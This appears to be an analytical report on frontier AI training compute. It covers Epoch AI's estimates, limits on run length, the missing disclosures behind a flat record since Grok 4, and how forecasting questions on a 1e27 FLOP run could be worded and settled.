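| Grok 4 | 3.7e26 | 1.2e27 | 5.0e26 |

All four models fall between the two projections. The Grok models are a fairer test because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data used to estimate the growth rates. They support Epoch's range of four- to fivefold growth, though by July 2025 the two projections differed by more than a factor of three, and Grok 4 was in the lower half of the range between them.

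A forecast made in 2020 would have been much less certain. Using data up to June of that year, Epoch found growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the top ten. Rounded to 3 and 7, these rates give forecasts of 6.5e24 to 6.9e25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 1.4e25 to 2.9e26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra's. Each model's estimated training compute falls within its range, but the second range spans a factor of 20.

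### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute can grow through more chips, longer runs or faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for models in the running top ten since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold.

On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in recorded compute, because Epoch didn't have all three numbers for every model. Utilization may explain some of the difference. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models, but Epoch considered this evidence too limited to include.

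Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 3 gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI, training GPT-3 took two weeks. The training used about 3 million chip-hours, which implies roughly 8,900 V100 chips.

| Factor | GPT-3 | Grok 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | About 8,900 | 80,000 | 9.0-fold |
| Length of run | 14 days | 128 days | 9.1-fold |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip | 125 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 7.9-fold |
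| Utilization | 23% | 40% | 1.7-fold |
| Training compute | 3.1e23 FLOP | 3.5e26 FLOP | About 1,100-fold |

If Grok 3's chips achieved 35% utilization instead of the assumed 40%, the training run took 146 days and its length accounts for more of the growth in compute. Either way, no single factor explains most of that growth. Training Grok 3 in two weeks, the length of GPT-3's run, would have required about 730,000 H100s.

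### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer that starts a long run commits to the training methods, and often the chips, available at the start, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to derive a formula for the best length of a run that must end by a fixed date.

Suppose that the amount of useful computation a developer gets per dollar and per day improves at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that ends at time T has to start at T − L, so its useful output is proportional to:

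L × e^(g(T − L))

A longer run increases the first term, but the earlier start reduces the second. The output is highest when L = 1/g. If only hardware improves, at the rate of 0.281 a year used in the 2022 calculation, the best length is about 3.6 years. If algorithms also improve, it is worth starting later, and the best length falls to 1.2 years.

Epoch AI later updated the rates to 1.35-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms. To convert these factors to continuous rates, one takes natural logarithms:

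g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 per year

L = 12 / 1.40 = 8.6 months

Given the uncertainty in the inputs, the limit on run length has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training runs of frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Grok 3 roughly fits this timetable. If its run lasted 128 days, or 4.2 months, the same growth rate would bring later runs to 8.6 months in spring 2027.

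The limit is soft. By the formula, a one-year run produces only 6% less useful output than an 8.6-month run, which a developer might accept to avoid buying more chips. A two-year run produces less than half as much as the 8.6-month run. The calculation assumes steady progress and a developer that buys its chips. A developer that rents has reason to wait and then run many more chips for a shorter time. Uncertainty about future budgets and technology also favors shorter runs.

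The calculation accounts for better algorithms because developers want a good model. Better algorithms don't add FLOP, so a developer who wanted only the compute record could ignore them and train for about 3.3 years, which would give a very large total and probably an outdated model. The 8.6-month limit is therefore a forecast of what sensible companies will do, not a cap on the compute a single run can use.

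Sevilla and colleagues found that when spending grows quickly, waiting for a bigger budget is better only if the developer can't change its hardware during the run. If it can add new chips as money comes in, it doesn't have to wait, and the growing budget by itself doesn't shorten the best run. In a case added in May 2026, which combines rising budgets, added chips and better algorithms, the best length is 10.2 months.

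If run lengths stop growing and nothing else changes, fivefold annual growth falls to about 3.6-fold, and the doubling time rises from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, for instance by spreading a run over several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the computing power behind frontier runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of Nvidia computing power has grown 2.3-fold. For the computing power behind these runs to grow much faster, developers would have to devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to single training runs, and that share can't rise forever.

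## What it means when the recorded maximum stops rising

Grok 4's training run is still the largest known to Epoch AI. By November 25, 2026, it had held the record for 504 days, or about 16 and a half months. The longest earlier gaps between records, after GPT-3 and after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each lasted about 14 and a half months, so the current gap is the longest by only about two months.

If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, it would be about 5e27 in December 2026. Fourfold growth would put it at 3.6e27. The recorded maximum is therefore between a tenth and a seventh of the trend value. It stays flat if developers stop training larger models, but also if they stop disclosing what they trained.

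There is almost no training compute data for 2026. Epoch AI's table of notable models ends in September 2025 and has no compute figure for any closed model released since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares three of the leading closed models of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but gives no training compute for any of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, so a backlog probably doesn't explain a gap of more than a year.

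The lack of compute estimates for 2026 models also affects other statistics. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but without those estimates the recorded count can't get near 30, however many such models developers have trained. In November 2026, Epoch republished its growth rate of fivefold a year since 2020. That rate seems to be based on the same recorded models and so can't show whether growth continued after 2025.

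### GPT-5 and the move to smaller runs

Some developers chose smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Epoch's explanation starts with post-training, which until about September 2024 typically used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. New methods for training reasoning models then improved post-training so much that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, that would reduce total training compute from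 2.1e26 to 2.2e25 FLOP. The tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies between benchmarks, so these figures aren't estimates for GPT-5.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead, but Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training needs a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training problems, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives from the outside, but its explanation fits a wider pattern. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models with state-of-the-art performance used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

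A shortage of chips also discouraged a larger training run. According to Transformer, another hundredfold increase in compute would have required about 1e27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that such a run needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, while OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. Using about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Grok 4 probably didn't make such a run more attractive, since Transformer reports that observers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

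Memory gave developers another reason to keep models small. A model generates text fastest when its parameters fit in the memory of a group of closely linked chips. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. If half of that is used for parameters at 4 bits each, it can hold 640 billion parameters. Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips and has about 14 terabytes, enough for about 14 trillion parameters on the same assumptions. Developers can split a model across several servers, but each transfer between servers adds delay.

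The limits on chips and memory have both loosened. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so You's minimum of 200,000 would have been about 11% of its capacity. Although the hardware shortage is a good explanation for the small runs of 2025, it doesn't explain a flat record throughout 2026 well.

### Reinforcement learning and experiments

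Developers also moved compute into reinforcement learning, but that compute still counts toward the record under the working definition. GPT-5's total fell because OpenAI apparently cut pre-training compute by much more than it added in post-training, which is possible only while post-training compute is small.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it used 1% as much compute as pre-training in September 2024, it would have used the same amount by May 2025 and ten times as much by September 2025. After that, each further tenfold increase would have raised a model's total training compute almost tenfold. Epoch therefore expected the rapid growth to end within about a year and total training compute to return to its earlier trend.

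More than a year has now passed. Reinforcement learning may have grown much more slowly than the estimate implied, perhaps because developers ran short of good training problems. Epoch had mentioned that risk, along with a shortage of high-quality text for pre-training. Alternatively, the largest totals may have risen without anyone outside the companies being able to record them.

The record excludes experiments, which take up most of a developer's research compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. The spending figures come from press reports of OpenAI's projections and are uncertain.

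Still, Epoch estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, so $9 billion would pay for about 18 runs of that size. A company could spend most of that budget on experiments and have enough left for a record run. Spending on experiments can explain why one company chose not to attempt a larger run, but it explains less well why every company would have made the same choice for 16 months.

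### Signs of larger runs that nobody has disclosed

Estimates of developers' total computing power offer some independent evidence, because they don't rely on what the companies disclose about particular models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five developers at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, counting other chips in proportion to their peak 8-bit speed. Matching Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The last column gives that number as a share of each developer's capacity.

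| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share needed to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 15% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 24% |

SpaceXAI is the successor to xAI, which merged into SpaceX in February 2026. By the middle estimates, each of the five developers could have matched Grok 4's training compute with less than a quarter of its chips.

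The quality of the evidence varies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases OpenAI's figure on the electrical capacity the company disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives a similar 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research and other uses.

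Computing capacity has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 20 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest site had 300,000 H100-equivalents when xAI released Grok 4. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 1.5 million. If the largest training run had grown in proportion to the largest site, it would have used 2.5e27 FLOP.

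GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate for a larger run. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's computing capacity did expand as Epoch expected. By the end of 2025, its site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 8.5e26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. That is four times Epoch's current estimate for GPT-4.5. But without a compute figure for Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the forecast was right.

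Astra's high score doesn't show whether training runs have grown either. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Better post-training could explain much of that improvement.

You's forecast is some evidence against very large runs. He told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a 1e27 FLOP pre-training run until 2027. But a model could stay below that level in pre-training and still pass Grok 4, especially with a lot of reinforcement learning added. At least one model released in 2026 probably took more than 5e26 FLOP to train. A run of 5e27 FLOP is much less likely, because completing it in 100 days would have taken about 84% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

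### What Colossus 2 could have trained

A site's capacity limits how much compute a training run there can use. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* relays Musk's count of 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips at Colossus 2, or 550,000 in total. At 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the speed that Nvidia measured in training on GB300s, 100 days of work comes to:

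550,000 × 1,060e12 × 8.64e6 seconds = 5.0e27 FLOP

This result matches the fivefold trend for December 2026, but it isn't evidence that the trend continued, because the calculation would give the same answer if the chips had spent all 100 days answering customers' questions.

The chip count needs checking because it comes from the company's chief executive, who gave it before November. SpaceX's filings for its stock market listing are a better source. According to The Decoder, they list 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s, with at least 220,000 more GB300s planned, which would bring the total to at least 440,000. Epoch AI estimated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of computing equipment and enough generation for about 900. It compared these estimates with the planned expansion and concluded that SpaceX had probably completed it by mid-June.

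Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents in August and 1.5 million in November. Epoch counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s. If the same factor applies to the GB300, those figures correspond to about 440,000 and 590,000 chips, so Musk's figure of 550,000 is plausible for the autumn. However, he also said that another 220,000 chips would be running within a week, which would have brought the total to 770,000 before November, well above Epoch's figure for that month.

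When the chips were switched on matters as much as how many there are. A model released in November can't have been trained for 100 days on chips that SpaceXAI switched on in October. The next table uses Epoch's estimates of the site's size at different times in 2026 and the same speed per chip.

| Period in 2026 | Approximate number of chips | Most compute the site could perform |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 to April 5 | 110,000 | 8e26 FLOP |
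| April 6 to June 30 | 220,000 | 1.7e27 FLOP |
| July 1 to November 4 | 440,000 | 5.1e27 FLOP |

A 100-day run that began on July 1 could have used at most about 4e27 FLOP, 20% below the result for 550,000 chips. The limit for a run that ended in June would have been far lower. Chips added partway through a period would raise these limits somewhat.

One run is unlikely to have had the whole site, because SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes coding software. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus sites, after a lower introductory fee in May and June (SpaceX filing, quoted in Willison 2026). Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, the monthly fee would rent about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The older site, Colossus 1, has about 280,000, so some 600,000 would have to come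 from Colossus 2, more than half of its August capacity. Prices may have changed since 2024, but even at twice that price, Anthropic would need some of Colossus 2.

SpaceXAI also needs chips to run Grok and to test new training methods. With 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the August total, it could complete a training run of 9e26 FLOP in 100 days. That would set a new record, but there is no evidence that such a run took place.

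Developers that can train across several sites aren't strictly limited to the capacity of one, so their limit has to include every site they could connect. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the compute for that model "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could have performed 6e27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, if the company had stopped serving customers and running experiments.

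### How a late disclosure rewrites the series

Suppose three models come out in 2026. The developer of model C publishes its training compute on release, but the developers of models A and B don't publish theirs until March 2027. The table shows which model holds the record before and after the March disclosures.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Series in January 2027 | Series in April 2027 |
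|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | Record | Record |
| A | February 2026 | 8e26 FLOP | Missing | Record |
| B | September 2026 | 2e27 FLOP | Missing | Record |
| C | December 2026 | 1e27 FLOP | Record | No record |

In January, the series shows that Grok 4 held the record for 17 months before C doubled it. By April, although nothing about the four models has changed, the gap after Grok 4 has shrunk to seven months, two new record holders have appeared, and C has lost a record that its developer may have advertised.

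Revised estimates can have the same effect without any disclosure. Epoch revised its figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but the changes happened not to alter the list of record holders.

Treating the flat stretch as data would also understate the growth rate. The record grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Counting the running maximum on November 25, 2026, as a new observation would spread the same increase over 6.5 years instead of 5.1 and lower the rate to 3.1-fold a year, even though the later date adds no information about how much compute anyone used.

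### Marking the last months as incomplete

Poleg warns readers of the monthly chart that recent values may change. Readers can easily miss such a warning when the line stays solid through the latest month. The chart would be clearer with a solid line up to the last period with good coverage and a dashed line over a shaded background after it. On a chart made in November 2026, the shading should start in October 2025, the month after Epoch's newest entry.

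The rule for removing the shading should depend on coverage as well as time. For example, the chart's maker could list the largest new model each quarter from each of the five developers in Epoch's survey, and keep the quarter shaded until at least four of those models have a compute estimate. The threshold would need to be lower for a quarter in which some developers released nothing. If a developer never publishes enough for an estimate, the shading might remain for years, which would accurately reflect the data.

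The chart can also show how much training compute the available chips could have supplied, as a separate band excluded from the fit. A suitable label for the dashed line would be "largest known run; no estimates for leading closed models released after September 2025".

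## Writing and settling forecasts of the next record

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether anyone will train an AI model with at least 1e27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, before June 2027. A company could release such a model and keep its training compute secret, so forecasters who correctly predicted the run might get no credit.

A forecasting question on the compute record has to specify a threshold and a deadline, define the quantity and the eligible models, and state whether the deadline applies to training, release or disclosure. It also has to name the source that settles the question and specify what happens if that source publishes nothing or later revises its figure.

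### Experiments and petaFLOP/s-days

In January 2021, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the most compute, in petaFLOPS-days, that any "AI experiment" would have used in training by each of several dates. The term could cover a Go program as well as a language model, and it could mean one training run or every run in a project. Rounding a petaFLOPS-day to 1e20 FLOP would also introduce error, lowering PaLM's total from about 29,000 petaFLOPS-days to 25,000.

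For one of the dates, Metaculus settled on 31,700 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.74e24 FLOP. That matches Epoch's total for Minerva, a variant of PaLM, so Metaculus may have counted a model that the working definition of the record excludes.

For another date, Metaculus has shown two different results with the same median forecast of 16,980 petaFLOP/s-days and the same forecaster scores. One result is 13,500, and the other, in a listing from October 2024, is 321,000. The lower result fits the scores better, because 321,000 is more than eight times the forecast's upper quartile and should have produced a poor score. The higher figure may be a display error or a later change made without recalculating the scores.

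Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on this group of questions in March 2025, although the last one isn't due to resolve until the end of 2030. In October 2024, the median forecast for a date that was still open was 71.9 million petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.2e27 FLOP. The middle half of the distribution ran from 6.1e26 to 9.5e28 FLOP, a factor of more than 150, and forecasters can no longer narrow it.

Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) uses a simpler unit and adds the word "estimated", which makes it a question about published figures. Its headline number is 5e26 FLOP, the same as Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The number has no year, so it could be either a forecast or a settled result.

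Even a threshold in plain FLOP can be misread because of its notation. A Metaculus question about the training compute of stolen or escaped AI models has a threshold of "10e26" for 2026. This literally means 10 × 10^26, or 1e27, but many people write "10e26" when they mean 1e26. Writing the number out once in words would prevent this tenfold misunderstanding.

### Dollars instead of operations

According to Hadshar, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million.

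Some teams thought that training costs had levelled off, and some expected a shortage of text to keep models small. One team predicted that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a DeepMind model from early 2022. Others expected competition between rich companies to push spending up. The Metaculus question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million for one year, about three to five times the tournament's medians for 2024. The Metaculus and tournament questions may define cost differently, so the comparison is rough.

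A dollar forecast can't be converted into FLOP without a price per operation, which changes as chips improve. "Spending" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the price of the chips or the cost of one training run. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100, including its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000, so the 80,000 chips in its estimate for Grok 3 would cost $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion to buy. One run costs much less because the owner can reuse the chips. Epoch puts the cost of the Grok 4 run at $490 million.

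### The annulled question about the US government

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would deem that a model had been trained with at least 1e26 FLOP before 2026. The 31 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, so none of the forecasts counted.

The most likely reason is that President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that day. The order's reporting threshold of 1e26 FLOP had given the government a way to make the finding needed to settle the question. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) explains that the revocation also reversed the creation of federal infrastructure for testing frontier models. Without the order, no official would have to say that a developer had exceeded the threshold.

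Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) gave an 89% chance that a president would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028, and that question resolved Yes on the day of the revocation. The rules of the compute question could have included a second source to use if the order disappeared. Four weeks after the annulment, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with well over 1e26 FLOP, so a question settled by Epoch's estimates would have resolved Yes ten months before its deadline.

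### How RAND would settle 1e27

RAND's rules avoid several of these problems. A developer's own statement takes priority over Epoch's estimate. A model counts if its publication date in Epoch's database is no later than May 31, 2027. Any kind of model is eligible, so a video generator could settle the question even if the largest language model fell short. Forecasters give separate probabilities for US and non-US developers, and both answers can be Yes.

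If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, RAND's staff will wait for Epoch's estimate. If that estimate qualifies, they will backdate the resolution to the day of publication and ignore any forecasts made afterwards. This stops people from earning points by predicting something that has already happened. But the rules set no limit on the wait, so a model from May 2027 could leave the question open for years.

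If Epoch is "no longer providing estimates of training compute," RAND staff will consult experts or other research organizations. This fallback would apply if Epoch closed its database. It is less clear whether it applies now, when Epoch still updates the database but has no compute figure for the leading closed models of 2026.

The rules also don't specify which stages of training count. Suppose a developer announces 8e26 FLOP for pre-training, and Epoch estimates 1.1e27 FLOP including reinforcement learning. The question could resolve No if the developer's statement takes priority, even though the two figures don't contradict each other.

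RAND will void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 1e27 FLOP. Grok 4 was published before then, and Epoch's estimate for it would only need to double to reach that threshold. That seems unlikely, but Epoch has more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch's confidence labels don't affect the result, so a speculative estimate of 1.01e27 FLOP would count the same as a confident one.

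Questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, are settled in other ways. One is whether media will report a training run in China above 1e26 FLOP before 2027, and the report must include "a clear and valid calculation". Newspapers seldom print such calculations, and a model that a Chinese company trained in another country wouldn't qualify. Another question, on the compute of the first model to reach a certain Anthropic safety level, will be settled by the first credible report. It closes in the year 9999, so there is practically no deadline for a disclosure.

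Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* concerns test scores, but it has a useful rule for revisions, which is to use the most recent official scores at the end of the year, including any changes Epoch has made by then. Using the latest figure instead of the first can reverse an answer. For example, GPT-4.5 passes a threshold of 1e26 FLOP only on Epoch's revised figure.

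### Forecasting the number of large models

Some forecasts concern how many models will pass a threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

Epoch first projects the largest run in each year by multiplying the money invested in the cluster by the chips' speed per dollar and the length of the run. In its median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year, speed per dollar 1.3-fold and run length 1.13-fold. These rounded rates give 4.4-fold annual growth in compute, close to the 4.6-fold trend that Epoch wanted the scenario to continue.

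Epoch then works out how far other models fall below the largest. It takes the distribution of training compute among models from 2010 to 2024, expressed as fractions of the largest run, and adjusts it so that a chosen number of models exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to publish that year and counts those above the threshold.

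If the largest run of a year takes 1e27 FLOP, every model with more than a tenth of its compute is above 1e26. The median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, after growth of 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2026. If the largest run takes 2e27 FLOP, the threshold falls to a twentieth of its compute, and more models pass 1e26.

Epoch built two other scenarios by changing the investment, the number of models published each year and the number close to the largest run.

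| Scenario | Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | First model above 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | $30 billion | 2029 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | $200 billion | 2028 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | $1 trillion | 2027 |

The assumptions come partly from judgment. Thirteen members of Epoch's staff forecast investment and the number of models near the frontier, and the chosen paths roughly match the average. Epoch also lowered the investment in 2030 after finding that its first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed too much electricity. Using the distribution's spread from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

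The recorded count is far lower than in any of the scenarios. Epoch AI has published estimates above 1e26 FLOP for Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and has a speculative one for Claude Opus 4. That makes four models, or perhaps three under the projection's counting rule, which treats models built on the same pre-training run as one.

Epoch based its median on past growth in the number of notable models with a known compute figure, so it implicitly assumed that developers would keep disclosing enough to estimate one. It had also considered counting all notable models and found that this made a fairly small difference, giving 88 models of all sizes in 2025 instead of 61. Neither extrapolation accounted for the possibility that the leading developers would all stop disclosing this information at around the same time. The forecast of 30 looks clearly wrong for the database count, but nobody can yet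 check it against the number of actual training runs.

### The largest run and the largest recorded run

The same distinction applies to forecasts of the record. The largest run that takes place depends on budgets, chips and developers' plans. The largest run that Epoch will have recorded by a deadline also depends on whether the developer releases the model in time, whether enough evidence reaches Epoch, and whether Epoch's estimate exceeds the threshold.

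When the largest model's training compute is close to a question's threshold, forecasters are partly predicting Epoch's estimation error, which can push the recorded figure either way. Suppose the threshold is 1e27 FLOP and Epoch's estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction. If the error is normal on a log scale, a model that really took 8e26 FLOP has a 37% chance of an estimate above the threshold, and one that really took 1.2e27 FLOP has a 39% chance of an estimate below it.

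Two people can answer the same forecasting question without noticing that they are predicting different events. An engineer who has seen the new data centers might give 95% that a 1e27 FLOP run will happen, while someone who watches Epoch's database might give 25% that the database will list one. Both could be right. Extrapolating the compute trend gives a forecast of whether the run will happen, but most forecasting sites score whether it is listed.

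### A worked forecast for 1e27

Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, the largest run only has to double to reach 1e27. At a growth factor of g a year, that takes log(2) / log(g) years. RAND's last eligible publication date, May 31, 2027, is 1.89 years after Grok 4's release, so the trend value on that date is:

5e26 × g^1.89

| Growth a year | Trend reaches 1e27 FLOP | Trend value on May 31, 2027 | Chance that the largest released model exceeds 1e27 |
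|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | February 2026 | 4.0e27 | 88% |
| Fourfold | January 2026 | 6.9e27 | 95% |
| Fivefold | December 2025 | 1.05e28 | 98% |

Fourfold and fivefold growth are within Epoch AI's interval, and threefold growth allows for the possibility that training runs stop getting longer. The last column allows for two errors, assumed to be independent and normal on a log scale. The estimate of Grok 4's total could be off by a factor of 3, and the largest run could be above or below the trend by a factor of 5, both as 90% intervals. The trend uses release dates, so it already includes the usual delay between training and release.

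The growth rate makes little difference here, because growth of only 1.44-fold a year would bring the trend to 1e27 FLOP by the deadline. The possibility that developers stopped scaling after Grok 4 matters more. Someone who gives that a 20% chance would lower the middle figure from 95% to about 79%, which includes the chance that Grok 4 itself took more than 1e27 FLOP.

The forecaster then multiplies by the chance that a qualifying figure appears, given that a developer has released such a model. In 2023, Epoch had compute figures for 44 of 70 notable base models, or 63%. It has none for the leading closed models released since September 2025. A 30% chance is a guess about midway between these rates. If four developers each release a model above 1e27 FLOP and each independently has a 10% chance of disclosing enough, the chance of at least one disclosure is 34%. But developers keep secrets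 for similar reasons, so the true chance may be lower.

| Growth a year | 15% chance of disclosure | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 13% | 26% | 53% |
| Fourfold | 14% | 28% | 57% |
| Fivefold | 15% | 29% | 59% |

Raising the growth rate from threefold to fivefold adds three points to the forecast in the middle column, while raising the chance of disclosure from 15% to 60% adds about 40. A forecaster should therefore spend less time refining the trend and more time working out which developers have a reason to publish a number, or which sites Epoch could use for a hardware estimate.

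The chance of disclosure to use in the forecast also depends on the question's rules. If the question closes for good on its deadline, the figure has to appear by then, which leaves very little time for a model released in May 2027. RAND's staff will wait for Epoch, so the forecast for their question should use the chance that a figure ever appears, which is higher. On these assumptions, about 30% seems reasonable for a strict deadline and roughly 40% for RAND's version. Neither number is the probability that the run takes place.

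### A model question

A better question would set the settlement date later than the release deadline, so that Epoch has time to produce an estimate. It would also count only models released after the question opens, so it wouldn't have to be voided if an older model turned out to be larger. Excluding estimates that Epoch labels "speculative" could throw out a good compute figure, because the label also covers parameters and data. Using Epoch's central estimate is simpler, as long as forecasters know how uncertain it is.

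A question that opens before the end of 2026 could read:

*By June 30, 2028, will a developer or Epoch AI have published a figure of at least 1e27 FLOP for the training compute of a language model released in 2027?*

1. The threshold is 10^27 floating-point operations, or one thousand million million million million. A multiply-add counts as two operations. The total includes pre-training, any inherited base model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including the generation of answers during that stage. It excludes training a separate teacher model, failed runs and research experiments.
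2. A language model is one that can answer general written questions in text. It may also handle images or sound, and its developer may be in any country.
3. The release date is the day the developer first made the model available outside the company or published a technical report on the finished model, whichever came first. It must fall between January 1 and December 31, 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time.
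4. A developer's public total settles the matter for its model if it covers all the stages in rule 1. A partial total settles it only if that part alone reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the central estimate in Epoch AI's public database applies, whatever its confidence label.
5. The person running the question saves a copy of the database on June 30, 2028, and uses the figures in that copy. Earlier revisions count and later ones don't. If Epoch has closed the database, its last public copy applies.
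6. If no qualifying figure exists on June 30, 2028, the question resolves No, even if most experts believe that such a model exists.
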